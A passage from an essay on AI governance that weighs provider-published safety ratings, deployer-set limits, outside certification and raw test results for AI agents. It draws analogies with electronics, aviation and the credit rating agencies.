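The electronics industry uses the first arrangement, and it is probably the best default for AI. A provider can test a model against professional attackers at a scale no shop could afford, while the deployer knows that its agent reads customers' messages and can issue refunds. The provider would have to publish its margin separately from its test results, so that the deployer does not add a second margin unknowingly. A deployer that found the rating too narrow could uprate the system and take on the responsibility. However, providers do not yet publish general ratings of this kind.

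For now, most deployers have to set their limits alone, as in Cuneo and colleagues' method. They can reuse a provider's test results, but only where the test conditions still hold. A firm that profits from a wider limit will be tempted to set one, so the person who sets the limit should at least not be the person whose sales depend on it.

Certification by an outside body makes the most sense where a failure could injure people or where victims have no contract with the deployer. Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates are one way to do this. Because new model versions come out every couple of months, a certifier would have to work much faster than aviation regulators do, or certify the enforced limits around the model rather than the model itself. Who pays the certifier also matters. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid the credit rating agencies, which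 gave high ratings to many securities that later failed.

Publishing only the raw results avoids giving a false impression of safety, and it suits a bank with its own testing team. It is little help to a shop manager facing a 30,000-word system card, or to the shop's customers. The results are more useful as an appendix to a rating, where a sceptical reader can use them to check the margin.
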